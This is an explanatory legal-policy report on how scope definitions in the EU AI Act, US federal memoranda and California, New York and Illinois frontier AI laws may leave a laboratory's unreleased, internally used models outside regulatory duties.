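# How scope definitions in AI laws leave laboratory work uncovered

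## What is the scope of an AI law, and how can laboratory work fall outside it?

The scope of a law is the set of systems, persons, places and times it applies to. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually set their scope in a page or two of definitions. A company has duties under the law, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, only if the company, the model and the time all fall within those definitions. Frontier laboratories, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models, are hard to cover with such definitions because much of their work happens before any customer sees a model, and some of it never leads to a product.

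The European Union (EU) has one general AI statute, the AI Act, which it amended in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The United States has no federal equivalent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found only a voluntary federal scheme under which companies may give the government access to models before release. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued memoranda on AI, but addressed them to those agencies. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have each enacted a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

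These laws are at different stages. Enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026), but the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Among the state laws, only California's is already in force; LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. New York's governor signed the final text of the state's law in March, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the site where large developers must register has opened, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but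 the audits start a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rules | Origin | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted June 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Digital Omnibus (EU) | Amendment to the AI Act | In force since 27 July 2026; moves high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
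| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Issued April 2025 | Instructions to federal agencies on using and buying AI |
| California SB 53 | Chaptered 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027; registration open since 10 November 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

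### What, who, where and when

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which discusses the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett divides scope into four dimensions: what a law regulates (material scope), whom it regulates (personal scope), where it applies (territorial scope) and when it applies (temporal scope). Legislators can define each one too broadly or too narrowly.

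On the first dimension, Schuett's example of an overly broad definition is that AI is any system able to achieve goals in the world, which covers programs that play board games. The same definition is also too narrow, because it excludes a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, which is exactly the kind of car that needs regulating.

Choosing whom a law binds raises a different difficulty. Under the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system takes over the original provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system, or if it puts its own name on the system and no contract allocates the duties otherwise. Slaughter and May see "a degree of legal fiction" in this, because many of those duties depend on knowledge or control that a user may not have. The state laws are narrower. CSIS notes that California's and New York's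 bind only developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have bound companies that supply computing power.

The clearest example of overreach is the AI Act's territorial scope, which includes providers outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. Slaughter and May observe that, read literally, this could bring a provider into scope because of a single AI-made post that originates in the United States and circulates on social media in Europe. The European Commission has since written in guidelines that incidental or unforeseeable use alone should not bring a provider into scope, but it has not explained how a provider proves that a use was unforeseeable.

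A law's scope in time depends on the date the law starts and on the point in a model's life at which a duty arises. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a published safety framework only from January 2028. If a company trains, uses and deletes a model during 2027, the model is gone before that duty begins.

### What a good definition has to do

Schuett also sets out six criteria for a legal definition. It should not include cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. It should be precise enough for readers to tell whether a given case falls under it, and understandable to non-experts. It should be practicable, meaning that the people who apply it can easily get the information they need, and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. He derives the rule against over-inclusion from the EU principle of proportionality, and the demands for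 precision and clarity from legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the United States. He treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act, she objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act on the model of California's law, SB 53. California's law allows some flexibility in its scope, since the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which companies it covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

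Few definitions meet all six criteria, and Schuett thinks that no definition of AI does. He would have legislators name the sources of risk directly: a technical method, an application or a capability. None of these meets all his criteria alone, because none covers every dangerous case, so he recommends combining them. For example, a law could cover facial recognition systems that are used for police purposes and based on one particular kind of machine learning. The combination is more precise and covers fewer harmless systems, but it has a drawback that he does not dwell on. Each condition added with an "and" can only narrow the law's scope, so a carefully targeted statute also offers more ways to fall outside it.

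### Four ways out of a law

Laboratory work can fall outside an AI law because it does not meet a definition, the event that triggers the law has not occurred, an exemption applies, or the work does not reach a threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an example of each.

The act concerns foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that a company builds solely to design proteins does not meet that definition, however hazardous the proteins, so the company has no duties under the act for that model. Location can also put a model outside the act, which applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State.

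A trigger is the event that makes a duty apply. New York requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. No report is due until a third party has access. Other duties in the act have different triggers, so some may already apply to a developer when others do not. Whether the law covers a laboratory therefore usually has to be determined separately for each duty.

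An exemption excludes something that a law's general terms would otherwise cover. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Without that clause, a private university that trained a large enough model would be a frontier developer, just as a company would. Definitions can also contain exemptions, which are easier to overlook there. New York's definition of deployment, for example, excludes giving a third party access to a model primarily to develop or evaluate it. Illinois legislators copied this wording and added the word "researching".

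A threshold is the part of a definition that sets a number, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations of training for a frontier model, or annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties. Thresholds deserve separate treatment because a company can calculate in advance which side it will fall on and plan accordingly.

### Exemptions, gaps and evasion

The university clause is deliberate, since New York's legislators put it under the heading "Exceptions". A drafting gap is an omission that nobody appears to have chosen. Both the New York and the Illinois texts contain a small one. They penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, but they don't define that term, although they define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer,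 but the legislators are very unlikely to have intended to leave that to a court.

A statute's silence is sometimes deliberate, however. No clause in SB 53 exempts suppliers of computing power, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had also written SB 1047, which would have bound them and which the governor vetoed. Only the bill's history shows that leaving them out was a choice.

A company that uses an exemption or a gap to stay outside a law does not violate it. The company may keep a training run below a threshold or delay a release, much as a taxpayer may hold an investment until a lower tax rate applies. A company evades the law when it is covered but hides or ignores that fact. New York can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, and a large developer that fails to report a safety incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

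Legislators and regulators sometimes adjust a law's scope to block a workaround they foresee. The EU wrote its rule on output partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. Draft Commission guidelines, which Slaughter and May quote, likewise classify a system's risk as a whole even if the provider has split it into parts. Such rules show that officials thought a workaround was possible, but not whether any laboratory has tried it.

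### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model takes many months to make. Researchers first train small models to compare designs, data and learning methods. Pretraining comes next. In this very large computation, the model learns to predict text, and often images or sound, from an enormous collection of data. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for successful attempts at a task. Throughout this process, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities.

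Internal deployment, which often comes before release, means using a model only inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is performing tasks and generating value, though only for its maker. The internal version may differ from the one customers later get. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can write to experimental code or launch training runs. Release comes last, when customers gain access through an app or a programming interface, or when the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download.

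In practice, the order is less clear. A model that writes code for its successor is both a working tool and part of the successor's development. Staff may go from trying it out to relying on it gradually, with no specific day when the change happened.

Product-safety law assumes that a product reaches the market on a particular day. The AI Act has two main triggers, both established terms of EU product law. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Putting into service is supply for first use there, including the provider's own use. This approach makes sense for ordinary goods. A faulty toaster endangers few people until a shop sells it, and many prototypes never reach a shop. A sale also gives the regulator a date, a responsible seller and a finished object to inspect, and complaints and press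 reports then reveal defects. Kwon and Casper argue that frontier rules have inherited these assumptions, especially that risk comes from outside users. They also argue that a model used inside a company produces no such complaints or reports.

Regulation starts earlier in other fields. Drug companies in the United States must submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test on people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. The comparison has limits, since a drug trial exposes people to the drug and a reactor can endanger people nearby as soon as it starts running. Whether an unreleased model poses similar risks depends largely on what its maker lets it do. Kwon and Casper concede that drawing the line too early could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

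### The example laboratory

This report applies each law to the same invented company, called the example laboratory. The company has offices in San Francisco and Paris and had revenue of $600 million in the previous calendar year. It used 2×10^26 operations to train a general model, which can carry out a wide range of tasks. For six months, its engineers have used that model to write code for its successor, and the company has not released the model to anyone in that time.

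## What counts as AI, and are rule-based and embedded systems left out?

The example laboratory's model is AI under EU, federal and state definitions because it learned from data and produces text and code that affect other computer systems. The definitions matter more for simpler programs, for AI inside ordinary products, and for deciding where one system ends and another begins.

### Where the definitions come from

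Most of the definitions are based on one of two texts. One is section 238(g) of the US defence authorisation act for 2019, which Schuett quotes in full. It lists five kinds of AI, and a system needs to fit only one. The first kind works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or learns from data. The second solves tasks that require human-like perception or planning, the third thinks or acts like a human, the fourth approximates a cognitive task through techniques such as machine learning, and the fifth acts rationally to achieve goals.

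The second text is a short definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In 2019 the OECD described AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress copied most of this definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 USC 9401). The OECD revised its text in 2023, and the EU adopted the new version almost word for word in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. California's SB 53 and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act also follow it closely.

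| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Outputs | Autonomy and learning | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Makes the outputs; no method named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Autonomy varies | None |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same, plus content | Both vary | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) and Recital 12 | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same, plus content | Autonomy varies; may adapt after deployment | Systems that run only on rules people wrote |
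| Section 238(g) | Only one of the five kinds mentions goals | Fits any of five descriptions | No list | Part of one description | None |
| 15 USC 9401 | Human-defined | Perceives, builds models automatically, uses them to form options | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Not mentioned | None |
| OMB M-25-21 | As section 238(g) | As section 238(g) | As section 238(g) | Any degree of autonomy, including none | Human-defined rules; exact repetition |
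| California SB 53 | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Any that can influence an environment | Autonomy varies | None |
| Texas | Explicit or implicit | Infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Content, decisions, predictions, recommendations | Not mentioned | None |

Under the older text, a company could claim that nobody had defined its model's objectives. The new wording rules out that argument by covering implicit objectives. The European Commission explains in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that these may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, so a goal that emerged during training still counts. The older text also left content out of its list of outputs, so it was open to dispute whether a poem or a computer program is a prediction, a recommendation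 or a decision.

California's SB 53 uses "artificial intelligence model" for roughly what the EU calls an AI system, but its duties depend on the narrower term "foundation model". A program can therefore count as AI under California's definition without being subject to the duties in SB 53.

### What "infers" requires in the EU

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They divide the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems with computing capacity. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act provides only that a system "may" exhibit it. A program is autonomous enough if it generates an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified, even if someone has to type in every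 input.

The definition therefore depends mostly on inference. Engineers usually use that word for the moment when a finished model receives an input and returns an output. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include the building phase, when developers use techniques that let the system work out how to get from inputs to outputs. Recital 12 names two families of such techniques: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. An element of the definition doesn't have to be present in both phases, so a model that stopped learning when its training ended is still AI.

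The Commission then describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition:

- **Optimisation aids.** These speed up or approximate established mathematical methods. One example is a learned model that stands in for the physics of clouds inside a conventional weather simulation, and another allocates bandwidth on a satellite.
- **Basic data processing.** A database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard that charts sales all follow fixed instructions.
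- **Classical heuristics.** A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote.
- **Simple prediction.** Such a system might forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The Commission excludes each of these groups for a different reason. Basic data processing involves no inference. The Commission accepts that optimisation aids can infer, but excludes them because they do not "transcend 'basic data processing'", and it treats many years of established use as a sign that they do not. Simple prediction systems may technically use machine learning, but the Commission excludes them because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. A developer may therefore have to consider the technique, its age and how well a cruder alternative performs. Age is the weakest of these tests, because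 every successful technique eventually becomes established.

The law firm Matheson complained, in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, that the guidelines did not give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for. The Commission rules out deciding automatically or from an exhaustive list whether a system counts as AI, and wants each system's architecture and functions assessed.

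### The US exclusion for human-defined rules

In M-25-21, the memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI, OMB adopts section 238(g) and adds four notes on how to read it. One excludes "robotic process automation", software that repeats routine office steps such as copying figures from one form to another. It also excludes any other system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and any system that learns solely by repeating an observed practice exactly.

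The word "only" makes this exclusion narrow. If a rule-based program gains one learned component that affects its behaviour, human-defined rules no longer account for everything it does. Under another note, a system does not fall outside the definition because it has few parameters, a simple type of model or little training data. OMB thus rejects the kind of reasoning the Commission applies to simple prediction systems.

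The memoranda instruct agencies and do not regulate private research, so for a laboratory these definitions matter mainly when the government is a customer.

### Three borderline programs

Suppose a hospital uses an expert system, a program that suggests a diagnosis by combining several hundred rules written by doctors. In its guidelines, the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they apply encoded knowledge to new situations by logical inference. But Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining which ones it means. Most plausibly, a program that chains rules together to reach a conclusion would be AI, while one that runs through a fixed checklist would not. The definition in M-25-21 is narrower here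 and would exclude both, because people defined all the rules.

By contrast, M-25-21 covers a logistic regression that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. The model multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It is covered because a computer chose the weights by fitting them to data on past loans, and M-25-21 does not exempt systems for being simple.

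In the EU the answer is uncertain. In its exclusion, the Commission mentions "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself falls outside the definition, or that only software that improves or speeds up such methods does. The first reading fits the Commission's reason, which is that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. But the Commission's description of supervised learning suggests that the bank's system is covered, because it learns from labelled examples and then generalises to new cases. A bank that relied on the first reading would therefore be taking a risk.

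The third program is a classical search that calls a language model. It generates possible next steps in a task, scores them and pursues the best. If it used a hand-written scoring formula, it would resemble the chess program that the Commission excludes. But because it uses a language model to score the steps, its choices depend on something that learned from data, so the whole program is very probably an AI system under EU law.

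OMB's M-25-21 reaches the same result in a different way. Its requirements apply to functions that implement or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025, as reproduced in the AGORA database). The search is covered because it relies on the model's scores, but a payroll database on the same server is not.

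The order can also be reversed, so that a language model writes the search program and people then run it without the model. The example laboratory is close to this situation, as a model has been writing its code for six months. The finished program is fixed code that does not learn, yet neither exclusion literally covers it, because no person defined the rules. That probably makes no difference, since the exclusions matter only for programs that meet the definition, and a fixed routine does not infer in the ordinary sense. However, the Commission's decision to include the building phase leaves some doubt, which its guidelines do not address.

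### AI inside other products

US purchasing rules exclude some products with embedded AI. The Advancing American AI Act, a federal statute on government use, excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded" from its definition of an AI system, and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), requires agencies applying this exclusion to consider whether the product is widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for an agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling and suggests phrases would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI functions would probably be covered.

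This exclusion concerns what agencies buy. M-25-21's rules on how agencies use AI mostly refer to "AI", a term that has no exclusion for common products. If an official used the writing assistant in an exempt word processor as the principal basis for refusing someone a benefit, the safeguards for high-impact uses would appear to apply, even though the purchase was exempt from the buying rules.

A later memorandum narrows the exclusion further for language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) defines a large language model as a generative model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to answer prompts in natural language. Agencies must request information about how such a model was developed and operates, even when a vendor has built it into other software. The memorandum has no exception for common commercial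 products, but agencies need not apply its requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The EU takes almost the opposite approach, since embedding AI in a product can increase the duties. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale).

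The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to products in Section A of Annex I alongside the product law. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and the sector's own legislation is supposed to supply the rest. The Omnibus amending the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit particular duties for Section A products where their own law already protects people at least as well. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) provides for separate machinery rules on AI, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

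The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition risked treating too many systems as high-risk, and building AI into a regulated product does not by itself give it a safety function. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, the definition would cover software that detects a passenger between the doors but not software that predicts which floors will be busy. The new provisions on safety components apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

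The high-risk duties for embedded systems start on the same day, two years after the Act's general application date. Those for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027 and cover biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. In the meantime, cars and medical devices remain subject to their own safety laws, so the delay leaves a gap in AI regulation but not in product regulation as a whole.

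General-purpose systems do not fit neatly into any of those fields. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, base classification on a system's intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem those uses part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's examples or marketing promoted them. For a laboratory that sells a general assistant, this matters much more than the definition of AI. But classification then depends on materials that a company writes mostly for customers, and an unreleased model may have few of them.

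### Edges that a frontier laboratory could use

None of the exclusions for simple or rule-based programs covers a large trained model. The exclusion for optimisation aids comes closest, because training a neural network is mathematical optimisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce a measured error. Read literally, the phrase "used to improve mathematical optimisation" describes a model that designs better training algorithms, which is a central task in automated AI research (the use of AI to build other AI).

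The argument fails under the Commission's own reasons for the exclusion. The systems it gives as examples do an established job faster, with similar results, and do not go beyond basic data processing. A general model that proposes experiments and writes the code for them does far more than that. There is a stronger case for excluding a small learned tool that only predicts which training settings will work fastest, but exclusion would make little difference because, as the Commission notes, the vast majority of AI systems are subject to no duties under the Act.

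Agent software, often called a scaffold, is a more realistic borderline case. It is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, and returns the results to it. A scaffold that programmers wrote by hand is not AI on its own under M-25-21, and probably not under EU law, but the scaffold and its model together clearly are. If a laboratory improves only the scaffold, the combination may become much more capable and may count as a new system under EU law, but there is no new model. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to foundation models, which they define by how developers trained them. Improving a scaffold involves no training, so a duty that arises with each new frontier model would not arise again.

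A company might also describe a system's parts separately, as a search tool, a classifier and a text generator, none of which sounds dangerous. This is unlikely to work in the EU, where the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing the risk of a divided system as a whole. Under the Omnibus text published by the European Union, anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on what information and technical access the provider needs. Components publicly available under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If another company turns a laboratory's existing system into a high-risk one, the laboratory must normally cooperate, unless it clearly ruled out that change beforehand.

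The distinction between a system and a model matters most. Article 2, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to providers who place general-purpose models on the market. Only the provision for systems covers putting into service, which includes a provider's own use. Recital 97 treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Commission expressly left the differences between the two out of its guidelines on the definition of AI.

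The example laboratory has both a model and a system. Its engineers work with the trained model through an interface that lets it read files and run code, so they use a system every day. The Act can therefore apply when the laboratory puts that system into service, but few duties follow, because writing software is not one of the high-risk fields. The heavier duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and for models Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. If the laboratory used the same system to rank job applicants in Paris, which is a high-risk use, the high-risk duties would be relevant from December 2027. The Act's categories thus give more weight to using the model in hiring than to using it to build a more capable successor.

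### Whether "AI" is a useful boundary

Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope, because he thinks no definition of it meets his criteria. He finds the existing definitions too vague, often because they replace "intelligence" with another term that is just as hard to define, such as "goal".

Schuett argues that although courts apply vague laws all the time, vagueness is a matter of degree and "AI" is an extremely vague term. Leaving the problem to judges would only change who has to solve it. He concedes that judges might be better at it, and attributes his preference for statutory definitions partly to his training in civil law. The Commission had just proposed the AI Act with a single definition of AI, which Schuett calls an "empty shell" because the proposal's real limits came from two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk applications.

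Much of that description still holds, although the final Act dropped the annex of techniques, and Annex I now lists product laws. The techniques appear instead in Recital 12, as part of its explanation of inference. More depends on the wording of the definition than in the proposal, which helps explain why the Commission needed guidelines on it. One of Schuett's complaints was that a recruiting tool using simple statistics would count the same as one based on supervised learning. The Commission's exclusion for simple prediction partly addresses this, but it creates the uncertainty about logistic regression.

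The case for a broad definition rests on this two-stage design. If counting as AI triggers almost no obligations by itself, including a harmless chess program costs its maker little, and legislators can concentrate on the later conditions. A broad definition is also harder to avoid by changing technique. Schuett himself rates the existing definitions as flexible, and considers it highly uncertain whether today's technical methods will stay in use. Simple programs can also do serious harm. A regression with ten weights can wrongly deny thousands of people a benefit, so OMB had good reason not to exempt small models. The main cost falls on companies with borderline software, which have to pay for advice on whether the law applies to them. The broad definition seems clearly better for regulating frontier laboratories, since they would gain most from a loophole and can easily tell that their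 models are AI.

Schuett's alternative of naming specific risks is also hard to apply to frontier work. He thinks that for future systems with general human-level ability, applications would be less useful as a legal boundary and techniques are too uncertain to rely on alone. He suggests that legislators define dangerous capabilities, such as "recursive self-improvement", an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". But the example laboratory's model improves a successor, and a lawyer could argue that the successor is a different agent and that the definition does not apply.

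## Does the EU AI Act apply to a model that is used but not released?

The Act probably applies if the company's staff use the model inside the EU, and probably does not if they use it only elsewhere. Both answers are uncertain because the Act never mentions internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, calls the question open and contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, which explicitly refers to internal use.

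Article 2(1)(a) treats systems and models differently, and the Omnibus kept that difference. Putting an AI system into service is enough to bring its provider under the Act, but putting a general-purpose model into service is not. The difference is large for a frontier laboratory because the duties that matter most to it (documentation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity) apply to models.

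The wording of the two triggers leaves some room for argument. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the Union market. The supply must be "in the course of a commercial activity", but it can be free. Putting into service, defined in Article 3(11), includes the provider's own use in the Union as well as supply to a deployer (the person or organisation using the system), but the definition mentions only systems. On the simplest reading, a laboratory that builds a coding tool around its model and uses the tool in Paris has put a system into service but has not placed a model on the market.

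### Four routes for an internal system

Pistillo identifies four ways in which the Act might cover a system that never leaves the company. The most natural is that the company puts the system into service for its own use. The Act does not define "supply", so Pistillo reads it as "making available", a sense taken from other EU product law. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, which can be internal, and the definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users are customers or employees. On this reading, a laboratory puts a coding agent into service on the day its staff in Europe can first use it.

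A court is unlikely to accept the objection that a laboratory cannot supply a system to itself, because that reading would make the words "own use" redundant. A laboratory could object more strongly on the basis of the phrase "in the Union", whose meaning here Pistillo thinks is unclear. For example, an engineer in Paris may use a system that runs on servers in Oregon. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, treats a product as put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union, which suggests that the engineer's location matters more than the server's. A system's intended purpose is also harder to establish when engineers built it for themselves and wrote no instructions.

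The Act could also apply to an unreleased system if "placing on the market" is read broadly. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on commodities linked to deforestation, such as cocoa and timber, goes further and defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in the trader's own business. If that definition also holds for the AI Act, a company that gives its own staff a system to use has placed it on the market.

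Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between the two triggers, since "putting into service" would then add only non-business uses. The drafters presumably had a reason for writing "on the Union market" in one definition and "in the Union" in the other, and a regulation about cocoa is weak evidence of what they meant.

The Act also applies to deployers that are established or located in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority. The text sets no limit on the kind of use, and it does not matter where the developer built the system. A San Francisco company whose Paris engineers use an internal coding agent would therefore seem to be a deployer. That the Act covers the company in this way is hard to dispute, but it adds few obligations. The heavier duties for general-purpose models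 fall on providers. Outside the high-risk fields, a deployer's main duty is disclosure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes duties to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which do not cover training code that an engineer asks a model to write.

Pistillo's remaining route to coverage is Article 2(1)(c), which applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when people use their system's output in the Union. A foreign laboratory might run an AI research system abroad and send the results to colleagues in Europe, who then build on them. Slaughter and May say the provision is partly meant to prevent circumvention. That purpose weighs against applying it here, since an American laboratory that does its own research in America is not circumventing anything. But the wording is broader than that purpose, and the Commission's assurance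 about incidental or unforeseeable use would not help a company that deliberately sends results to its own European office.

Under Article 3(3), a company is the provider of a system if it develops the system and then places it on the market or puts it into service. On a strict reading, both events need a link to the Union. A laboratory that uses a system only in California has done neither, so it is hard to call it a provider. It would still be a deployer, which is enough for Article 2(1)(c) to apply, but it would have only a deployer's duties.

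The argument from own use in the Union is the strongest of these because it relies on the fewest borrowed definitions. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same four routes by an AI safety organisation, treats it as a "clear-cut rule" that making available or using a system or its output in the EU triggers the Act, although it also calls the question open. Even a clear rule would change little for systems alone. The European Commission reports an estimate, made when the Act was still a proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, and a tool that writes software is very likely among them. Covering the system therefore matters mainly if it also brings in the model inside it.

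### When an internal model counts as placed on the market

Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system. When that system is "made available on the market or put into service", the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for own use. A laboratory that adds an interface and tools to its model has therefore made a system, and it puts that system into service by letting staff in the Union use it. The model then counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply alongside those for systems.

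Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the wide reading of "placing on the market", and argues that it covers nearly all serious internal use, because a model can do little for its maker until someone connects it to files, computing power and a way of running code. His example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the agent's underlying models. Even a chat window for employees is enough to turn a model into a system. A model that nobody has yet built into a system remains uncovered.

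This step's weak point is that it rests entirely on a recital, and recitals explain a law's articles but do not create rules. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital may help to interpret a rule. Discussing a different provision in the same chapter, he relies on cases holding that a recital cannot depart from the articles. Which principle fits depends on what the company does with the system. If it sells a chatbot, the model inside plainly reaches the market too, and Recital 97 only confirms this. If it uses a system privately, nothing has reached a market in the ordinary sense, and the recital seems to add something that Article 2(1)(a) left out, as a laboratory contesting a fine would argue.

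It is also unclear whether legislators deliberately left out "putting into service" for general-purpose models. Pistillo speculates that they saw no need to include it because the recital already dealt with it, which would make the omission a matter of drafting style. But the same article of the Act mentions both triggers for systems and only one for models in a single sentence, and courts usually assume that such a visible difference is intentional.

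The next sentence of Recital 97, however, says that "in any case" the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would cover a model that drafts minutes of staff meetings. It would not cover one that ranks job applicants, because that affects their rights, or one that answers customers' requests, because the service depends on it.

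It is much harder to say whether writing code for a successor model is "essential for providing a product." The successor will be a product, and the work looks essential if the company could not build it on time without the older model. The company could reply that no third party is receiving anything yet, and that its engineers could write the same code more slowly by hand. The second argument weakens as a company delegates more of the work. It fails if the same model also maintains the software behind a service that customers already use.

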